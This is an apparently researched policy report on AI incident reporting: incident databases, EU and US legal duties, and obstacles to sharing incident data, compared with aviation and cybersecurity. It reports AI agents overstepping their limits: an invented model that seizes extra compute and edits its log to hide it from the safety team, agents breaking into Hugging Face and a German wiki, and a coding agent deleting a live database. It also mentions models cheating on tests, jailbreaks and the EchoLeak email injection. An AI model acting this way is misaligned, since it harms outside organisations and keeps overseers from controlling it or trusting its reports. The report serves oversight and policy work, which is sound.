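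Disclosures and demonstrations may be the best source of early warnings. They mostly describe failures that have not hurt anyone yet, which gives developers time to act but also distorts the Registry's overall share of harm. The EchoLeak disclosure described a way to steal data through an AI assistant before anyone had documented harm to a customer, and a company could have tested its own assistant the same week.

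It is less clear how often such warnings come true. The Registry can hold separate records for a vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it, so someone could count how many disclosed vulnerabilities attackers later exploit. A low number would be hard to interpret, though, because companies fix many flaws once they hear about them.

A more direct test would be a *hindcast*, which applies a method to the past to see how well it would have worked. Researchers could give a panel every record up to the end of 2024, ask which new kinds of failure to expect in 2025, and compare the answers with what happened. A second panel without the records would show whether the records made any difference. People who lived through 2025 would find it hard not to rely on hindsight, so it might be better to have the panels make predictions about 2027 now and check them later. McGregor listed hindcasting,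 nowcasting and forecasting among possible next steps for NIST.

### Has a database prevented a repeat?

There is still no good evidence that an AI incident database has prevented a particular failure from recurring. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk. Richards and colleagues conclude that the AI Incident Database has so far fallen short of its original aim of helping developers avoid one another's mistakes, although they consider it valuable for studying how society responds.

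Some evidence points to smaller benefits. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which university students understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them after using the database in a machine learning course. That may affect what the students build later, but nobody has followed them to find out. Publicity about one company's failure can also lead another to act, as when Anthropic found its own agent incidents after reading about OpenAI's. But that information came directly from OpenAI, and Anthropic would have seen it without a database.

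Repeated incidents are easy to find. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes in one group of incidents alone. They also describe how Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests, one of which led to a successful lawsuit. The lawsuit is a more likely reason for the change than a database entry. But prevented failures leave no record, so such cases do not prove that databases are useless. If an engineer reads about Replit and cuts an agent's access to the live database, any deletion this prevents will go unreported.

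Turri suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, set up before anything goes wrong. This would help warnings reach the people who can use them. If one town found that its benefits software was wrongly rejecting people, an official could look up which other towns used it and warn them. The register would also show how many organisations had the software, which would give analysts part of the denominator they lack.

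Researchers could test whether such warnings work without waiting for more failures. They could choose incidents with an obvious precaution, such as keeping coding agents away from live data, and send the details to half of a group of companies that use similar systems. Six months later, they could check which companies had taken the precaution. This would measure only whether companies act on a warning, but that is much easier to observe than whether the warning prevented a failure.

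## Which AI incidents must be reported to governments?

Public incident databases depend on what journalists and researchers happen to find. Governments can instead order companies to report. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California passed a law that September, and New York followed in December. Older laws on data breaches, medical devices and car crashes also cover some AI incidents, but these are the main EU and US duties written for AI:

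| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
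| To whom | National market surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What becomes public | No routine publication | No routine publication | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | A yearly report from the office |
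| In force | Not yet | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### The two EU duties

A *provider* under the AI Act is roughly a developer that puts a system or model on the market under its own name. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring, policing or dispatching ambulances. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

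- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers must report incidents involving critical infrastructure within two days, those involving a death within ten and all others within 15. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that this period begins once the provider knows of the event and has found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This protects evidence, although it could slow down a provider that wants to retrain a faulty model quickly.

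A deployer that identifies a serious incident, as it often will before the provider does, must inform the provider and the authorities.

A page from the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave August 2026 as the start date of Article 73. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, including Article 73, to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The four outcomes already matter because Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident.

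Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

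Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the EU's Code of Practice does for companies that choose to sign it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI has signed the whole Code, and that the Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Like Article 73, the Code also allows two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

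### The two state laws

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
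4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth kind does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such deception. A *catastrophic risk* is, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law includes only harm caused in certain ways, such as by a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

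The developer has 15 days to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reporting to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version uses California's definition instead. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report, so from January a company subject to both laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

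### Two invented events

The main difference is that the EU requires reports only after harm has happened, while California and New York also require them for some events before any harm.

In the first case, a small company sells a town the software that ranks its emergency calls. The software ranks a heart attack as minor, the ambulance arrives late and the caller dies.

In the second, a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model for routine coding. The model gives itself extra computing power and edits the activity log so the safety team won't notice. An engineer spots the missing entries and stops the model before anyone is hurt or anything leaves the company.

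| | The late ambulance | The edited log |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Yes, within 10 days, once the duty is in force | No: not a high-risk system, and no harm |
| Article 55 | No: the software doesn't use a model with systemic risk | Probably not: no harm, and the model is unreleased |
| SB 53 | No: the software doesn't use a frontier model | Yes, within 15 days, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
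| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | The same test, with 72 hours to report, from January 2027 |

Neither event is clearly reportable under both EU and state law. Even if the ambulance software ran on a frontier model, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the death, because ranking a call wrongly is a mistake rather than a loss of control.

Whether SB 53 requires the developer to report the edited log depends on the word "materially", and the developer makes that judgement first. If the model had taken the computing power openly, without deception, the law would not apply, because its clause on loss of control requires a death or an injury. SB 53 is therefore much narrower than the category of control incidents that NIST and its partners defined in October, which requires neither deception nor harm.

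The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow SB 53's reporting requirement is. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were taking a hacking test. One could argue that they deceived OpenAI, but on a plain reading SB 53 probably did not require a report. OpenAI did report the case to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. California's law is broader than the EU's in its coverage of deception without harm, but narrower in another respect.

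The Next Web points out another gap in the EU's rules. Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal and had never been released. SB 53 handles this better because its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

### What OpenAI reported to the EU

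OpenAI's other cases show how uncertain the EU threshold is. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson said that the company had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a story about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. The Next Web also reports that the filing concerned the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesperson's statement is probably the better evidence. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay".

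Euractiv's article is mainly about a different case, in which OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, though, the incident does not clearly involve any of the four harms that must be reported.

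Outsiders made both the wiki and RubyGems cases public. A duty to report does little if the company does not notice the incident, and it gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them, though the developers may do more than they publish.

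### What the forms ask

Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's report form with a proposal from the OECD and another from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause; root causes can wait for the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as misuse, human error and overreliance; failures of data, model or system | Detailed categories from the start |
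| System | Database ID, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How and where people used it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets |
| Impact | Mainly effects on users | Effects on many groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Also how often the harm occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether people had a choice |

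The Commission's form would be the easiest to fill in during the first week, when the provider of the ambulance software may know little more than that a call was ranked wrongly. Its weakness is that it focuses on users, and the user here is the dispatcher, not the person who died. The OECD's form handles this better and would also show whether the software acted alone or a dispatcher approved its ranking.

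The basic questions in all three omit the prompts, reasoning and activity logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend for investigating agents. They noted in 2025 that a draft of the Code of Practice called for "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not explained how to do it or what information to use. A company can hardly attach thousands of pages of logs to a first report, but an authority could require it to keep them.

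Small ambiguities could also make the data unreliable. The Commission's form asks for an incident's end date, which could mean the day the provider fixed the software or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues suggest linked initial, follow-up and final reports, with each answer in the initial report marked as known, estimated or unknown. The labels are a good idea because a guess in an initial report could otherwise enter official statistics as a fact.

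The Commission has said that filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The Commission can still investigate what the report describes.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that Article 73 is partly meant to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks. A duty to report only after someone has suffered serious harm serves that aim poorly. CSET researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argue that companies should have to report near misses and all incidents, whatever their severity.

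Reporting near misses can reveal patterns sooner, because near misses are usually more common than disasters. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries already collect them systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Wider reporting would also help with harms that look trivial one at a time but add up, such as slowly growing bias in a loan model.

If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' message board within 15 days of noticing it in late May 2026, the AI Office would have known by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office might then have asked who else had seen such behaviour. But it could not yet enforce anything in June, and nobody can know whether its staff would have recognised the danger.

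The usual argument against requiring companies to report near misses is the workload. Suppose a developer's products handle a billion conversations a day and one in a million is a near miss, which makes 1,000 reports a day. If an official needs half an hour to read each one, the authority needs more than 60 full-time readers for that company alone, and an important report could easily go unread. BSA (2025), a software industry group, wants reporting to focus on serious harms, such as those that materially affect people's health or safety. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to write the reports, but the burden on authorities is also real.

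Most of this objection applies to a duty to report every near miss separately. A regulator could ask for individual reports only of events that could plausibly have caused severe harm, and for a monthly count of the others. SB 53's clause on deception already works a little like this, since it covers only one dangerous kind of event. An obvious next step would be to add cases where agents enter other people's systems without permission, whether or not they deceive anyone or cause damage. Such cases are rare enough to read individually, and the victim may not know about them.

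### The Commission's enquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported that week in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

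In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the same report. Virkkunen did not name any company, but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

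The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says it may do so in December or January, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU.

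The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor fit for an agent that got out by accident.

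The Commission's case looks stronger on risk assessment than on reporting. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, and a company can plausibly say the duty to report was unclear in the other cases. A company would find it harder to explain why a test of hacking skills had a path to the internet.

### What regulators have published

No regulator appears to have published lessons from the AI incident reports it has received under these laws. The closest thing so far is a presentation that the AI Office gave on 16 November to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers. The presentation covered developments in AI, including incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

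California will probably be the first government to publish information from mandatory incident reports. SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law, but requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may struggle to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which developer was involved. Even a count of reports would be new information, because outsiders do not know whether the office has received any.

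## What limits the sharing of incident data between organisations?

Companies send mandatory incident reports to a government office, and other companies rarely learn what is in them. Developers and deployers therefore need other channels to learn from one another's failures. The two main ones in the United States are a private arrangement among the largest AI developers and a scheme open to organisations that contribute an incident of their own. The government has planned a third since July 2025.

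### The channels that exist

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has had the job of building a private channel since its launch in July 2023. Its members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what companies could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and all the members signed in March 2025. The forum's May 2026 brief names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange three kinds of information:

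- *vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- *threats*, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate models
- *capabilities of concern*, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or to act on its own

The agreement's list does not include incidents. A company can share what an incident revealed about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability, but a report of a wrongful arrest or a biased loan model would normally fall outside the agreement.

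The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements, but it has not described any of them or said how many items members shared.

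The Hugging Face break-in is a rough test of the arrangement. Model autonomy is one of the forum's examples of a capability of concern, and OpenAI had its first warning signs in May. Members may have warned each other without disclosing it, but as far as is known, Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the more open scheme. It launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies, and the scheme accepts both attacks and accidents (MITRE, 2024). The scheme grew out of ATLAS, a knowledge base of the ways adversaries attack AI systems (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). An organisation that submits an incident can join a group that receives anonymised data on other members' incidents (IT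 Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to speed up the sharing the following year. There appears to be no public count of submissions, so it is hard to tell how much the scheme is used.

The planned channel for incident data is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). In cybersecurity, an ISAC collects warnings from companies in one sector and passes them on to the others. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI Action Plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office to create one for AI. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue", with no known completion date. The centre does not appear to have opened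 since.

| Channel | Members | What they share | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | Jailbreak collections, safety protocols, guidance |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that submit an incident | Anonymised attacks and accidents | No public count |
| AI-ISAC | None yet | AI security threats | None yet |

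The delay may matter less than it seems, because the government has other channels. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security incidents, which covers how those who share are protected and what the agency does with the information. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would exchange information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to flag incidents to the government.

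A company with incident data to share may not know where to send it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA, the agency with the most experience in this work, was absent from public discussion of the task force. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing information-sharing centres. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the answer, but a hospital that already trusts its sector's centre is more likely to report there than to a new body.

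### Reputation and liability

Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Three weeks later, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most of the others were presumably minor incidents, duplicates or false alarms, but companies clearly know about far more incidents than they publish.

A company that discloses a failure risks bad publicity, losing customers to competitors and giving injured people evidence for a lawsuit. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a developer might hesitate to restrict a faulty model. Disclosing an old failure carries the same kinds of risk, but without the benefit of ending the harm, which restricting a model provides.

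A deployer can also face legal claims for reporting problems with someone else's product. Suppose a hospital tells other hospitals that a supplier's AI system misses tumours, and the supplier disputes it. CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing* draws on the work of a task force that considered the legal claims a company could face for sharing information about risky suppliers, including defamation, commercial disparagement and breach of contract. Defending such a case could be expensive even if the hospital won.

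The usual way to protect a company's reputation is for an intermediary such as MITRE to remove its name before sharing the lesson. This works well for hospitals, because there are thousands of them, but much less well for frontier developers, because there are few. If a report describes agents that broke out of a large-scale hacking test, most people in the field could guess the company within a few tries.

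The best remedy for liability is a law that protects the act of sharing. It should stop courts from using the shared report as evidence, but still let an injured person sue and prove the injury from other records. A law that cancelled liability for the incident itself would encourage companies to share reports, but it would also give them less reason to prevent future incidents.

### Competition law and trade secrets

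Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate prices or output, and talks about safety can lead them to do so. Suppose two developers discover that their next models can both help an amateur make a pathogen, and agree to delay release by three months. The delay may make the public safer, but a competition authority could see it as an agreement between rivals to restrict supply.

The Frontier Model Forum handles this with a narrow agreement and lawyers. A broader solution is a legal exemption, which the US already has for cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. This probably covers information about a stolen model or a malicious prompt.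 It would not cover information about an agent that pays wrong refunds, because that is not a cyber threat, so companies sharing it would still be subject to ordinary competition law.

Trade secrets limit sharing because a good explanation of a failure often reveals how the product works. To explain why a model cheats on tests, a developer may have to describe how it rewarded the model in training, which rivals would want to know. The forum's agreement allows members to use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning for incidents. This restriction is hard to enforce because an engineer who has learned a rival's training method still knows it when moving on to other work.

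Sharing a test is often better than sharing an explanation. A developer could give others a set of tasks on which its model cheated, without revealing how it trained the model. The others would learn whether their own models cheat too, but not how to fix them.

### Private conversations and dangerous details

Logs are the best evidence of what an AI system did, but they often contain what users told it. Removing names may not be enough to protect those users, because a neighbour could identify someone who mentioned a rare illness, a small town and an employer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that privacy concerns remain even when organisations replace names with codes or combine records, because attackers can re-identify people.

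A company can instead share a fictional conversation that triggers the same failure. Staff would have to test it, since a model might encourage one user's delusion only after weeks of particular messages. If no fictional version works, the company could let a few investigators examine the original conversation on its premises. When the failure involves an agent, a list of the commands it ran may be enough, without the user's words.

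Some incident details are dangerous to share, such as a successful jailbreak, which readers could copy. In ordinary software, researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract data through its AI assistant, before the details became public. But developers can seldom remove a jailbreak as cleanly as they patch a program, and the same prompt may work on several companies' models.

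The sensible response is to share in stages, starting with the developers whose models have the flaw. The forum plans to pass some tools and resources to a wider group without publishing them, because they would be too useful to attackers. Only the details that make an attack work should be kept secret. A warning such as "Attackers can hide instructions in calendar invitations" is useful to thousands of companies and gives a competent attacker very little new information.

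### Definitions and divided knowledge

Companies that are willing to share incident data may still produce data that can't be combined, because they define an incident differently. One company might count every test run in which an agent reached the internet and report 5,000 incidents, while another counts the configuration mistake behind all those runs and reports only one. Sidhu and colleagues think competing definitions cause more friction than competing taxonomies, because a definition also determines legal duties.

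Companies can exchange useful records without agreeing on a single definition if the records share a few fields, such as what the system did, which version it was, whether anyone suffered harm and what stopped it. MITRE's scheme uses STIX, a standard format that security tools already use to exchange threat data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) lists the kinds of detail worth sharing: the affected AI components, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. All of these except the attacker would apply to the shop with the wrong refunds, since nobody attacked it.

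The common fields should also cover causes. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak compared three public collections of AI incidents and found that the collections' categories focused on sector or place and missed critical information on causes, impacts and responses. They also recommend longer timelines than other disciplines use, recording every change to the data and every retraining of the model, because the version of the system that failed may no longer exist a month later.

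A company that has only some of the facts can't report an incident fully, even on a perfect form. The shop in the earlier example could trace its wrong refunds to a new returns policy combined with an updated model, but only the developer knew what had changed in the model. If neither told the other, the shop would report a badly worded policy as the cause, and the developer would have no reason to warn its other customers.

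Contracts are probably the quickest remedy. A developer can promise to tell customers about serious failures elsewhere, and customers can promise to report failures with the model's version number. The developer can then pass information about failures between everyone who uses its model. But it has a commercial reason to play down the model's faults, so the contract should also let customers warn outsiders.

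### Six firms with one incident each

Most of these obstacles raise the cost of disclosure for the firm that discloses, while the benefits go to others. In an invented example, disclosing an incident would cost a firm 10 in legal fees, lost sales and staff time, but would save five other firms 4 each by helping them avoid the same mistake. The total saving would be 20, so the six firms together would be better off by 10. But the firm that decides whether to disclose would lose 10, so it keeps quiet.

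Suppose each of the six firms has one such incident a year. If all six disclose, each pays 10 and saves 20, so each gains 10. But a firm would gain more by keeping quiet while the other five disclose. The table shows how different rules change a firm's choice when the other five disclose.

| Rule | Result if the firm discloses | Result if it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | +10 | +20 |
| Only firms that disclose receive the others' information | +10 | 0 |
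| Legal protection cuts the cost of disclosure from 10 to 3 | +17 | +20 |
| Both of the above | +17 | 0 |
| A fine of 60 for silence, with a 20% chance of discovery | +10 | +8 |

Reciprocity works here because a firm must share its own incident data to learn from others, but a sharing group needs enough members to start. A firm that joined two others would lose 10 and save 8, so it would stay out until at least three others were sharing. With legal protection alone, a firm would still do better to stay silent, but protection makes reciprocity much easier to start, because a firm that loses only 3 by sharing would gain from joining a single partner.

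Reciprocity has two other weaknesses. A firm with three incidents a year would pay 30 to disclose them all and save 20, so the firm with the most to teach is the least likely to join. And if one submission is enough for membership, as in MITRE's scheme, a firm can submit its most harmless incident. If every firm does that, members will learn little from one another. MITRE could reduce this problem by asking members to rate how useful each submission was.

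The fine works in the table only because the other firms learn from each report. If the regulator keeps the reports to itself, each firm pays 10 and saves nothing, leaving all six worse off than if they had all kept quiet. The regulator may find the reports useful for supervising companies, but other firms benefit only if it passes the lessons on.

### What aviation did

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain ridge on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews.

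The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. But pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone, took over running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA continued to pay for it.

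A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a report, usually about a mistake or a hazard that did not end in an accident. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the part of the form with the person's name on it, remove identifying details from the rest, and add the record to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

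The person who reports also gets limited immunity. The FAA can't use the report to punish them. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension under these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the person has had no other violation in the past five years
- the person sent the report within ten days

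Turri and Dzombak report that the ASRS has received over a million reports, and they credit confidentiality for the strong participation. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because airlines also improved their training and equipment. After the crash of Flight 514, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which would have reduced such crashes even if nobody had reported anything. The best evidence for the ASRS is the more modest fact that it regularly brings in accounts of mistakes that no crash would have revealed.

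AI lacks several of the conditions that helped incident reporting work in aviation. The FAA could offer pilots immunity because it controlled their licences, which they feared losing. AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or being fired. A government would therefore have to protect them from their employers, which is harder than promising not to punish them itself.

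Pilots also follow common procedures in a limited number of aircraft types, so one crew's mistake is probably relevant to thousands of other crews. Turri and Dzombak note that AI failures have tended to be specific to a system and its setting. This may be less true now that many products run on the same few models, but the shop's refund problem still depended on one sentence in its own policy.

A plane crash also leaves wreckage, so aviation already had a nearly complete accident record to which it could add confidential reports. *How Can A Board Become Aware Of Incidents?*, which reports on a workshop about investigating cyber incidents, points out that these usually have no crash site, so investigators first have to find out that something happened. The same is true of many AI failures.

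AI companies could still easily copy the ASRS's practice of taking reports from individuals, who do not need permission from their employer's lawyers. The main AI channels are built for organisations. Some OpenAI employees knew for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki before journalists revealed it, and one of them might have reported it if there had been a trusted, confidential channel. NIST could plausibly run one, because it has technical expertise and cannot fine anyone. The defence department would be a worse choice because it buys AI, and developers may not want to admit their failures to a customer.

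### What cybersecurity did

The first ISACs formed after a presidential directive in 1998. A bank that suffers an attack can send its sector's centre an *indicator*, such as the address of the attacker's server. The centre removes the bank's name and passes the address to other banks, whose systems can block it within minutes. The bank can share an indicator with little risk because it mainly describes the attacker.

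Some AI information is similar, since a developer can add a jailbreak that another company has found to its own filters. But most malfunctions have no equivalent of a server address, and understanding one may require the details about the product and its users that the company wants to protect.

*IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, states the government inspectors' conclusion in its title. The firm's lawyers helped to get the 2015 law passed, so they are not neutral. However, DHS's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The same office's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had no final plan for continuing the service if the law expired.

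The law expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended through 2035.

It is hard to tell from this episode how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that sharing had changed little, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. The protections were in force for most of that time, and companies with established habits and contracts were the least likely to stop. AI companies resemble the newcomers, so they may need the protection more. Daniel wants Congress to add terms for AI, such as *distillation attacks*,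 in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Companies also lost a protected place to meet when DHS closed its council for talks between government and critical industries in March 2025, as FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts. A replacement now exists, but its charter omits the liability protections that had let executives speak candidly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

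Even when protection exists, companies may not know what it covers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Information Sharing U.S. Legal and Regulatory Guidance* finds that they are often unsure what they can share and how. Clear guidance takes little effort to write, and guidance for AI could be published before Congress acts.

Cybersecurity's other precedent is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE runs with US government funding. Since 1999, it has listed publicly known software flaws and given each a number. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Software companies, customers and security firms can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Customers can also use it to search their systems for the flaw and check whether a patch exists.

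CVE avoids much of the incentive problem because an entry describes a flaw and doesn't have to name anyone harmed by it. Outside researchers can also report flaws that the manufacturer would rather keep quiet. The list has succeeded as a common language, and security tools around the world rely on it. But giving a flaw a number doesn't fix it, and the people who maintain such lists can fall behind. NIST used to add context, such as severity, to entries in general, but Daniel says it now does so for only some. In April 2025 the CVE programme nearly lost its funding.

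AI flaws that someone can reproduce and fix, like EchoLeak, already fit the CVE list. A model's tendency to flatter users does not fit well, because it varies with the conversation, may change with every update, and has no clear point at which it is fixed. MITRE compares AI Incident Sharing with CVE, but this makes the newer scheme look better than it is, because anyone can read CVE without contributing, and CVE entries describe flaws, which are easier to admit to than harm.

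### How much should companies share, and with whom?

The Frontier Model Forum makes a reasonable case for limits. A narrow agreement brings together the engineers who work on a particular risk and gives them information they can use. Broader sharing can send them too many reports with no clear relevance. The forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This concern is only partly justified. A private conversation should not create a duty to report, but an incident that the law covers should go to the regulator whether or not the company has discussed it with rivals.

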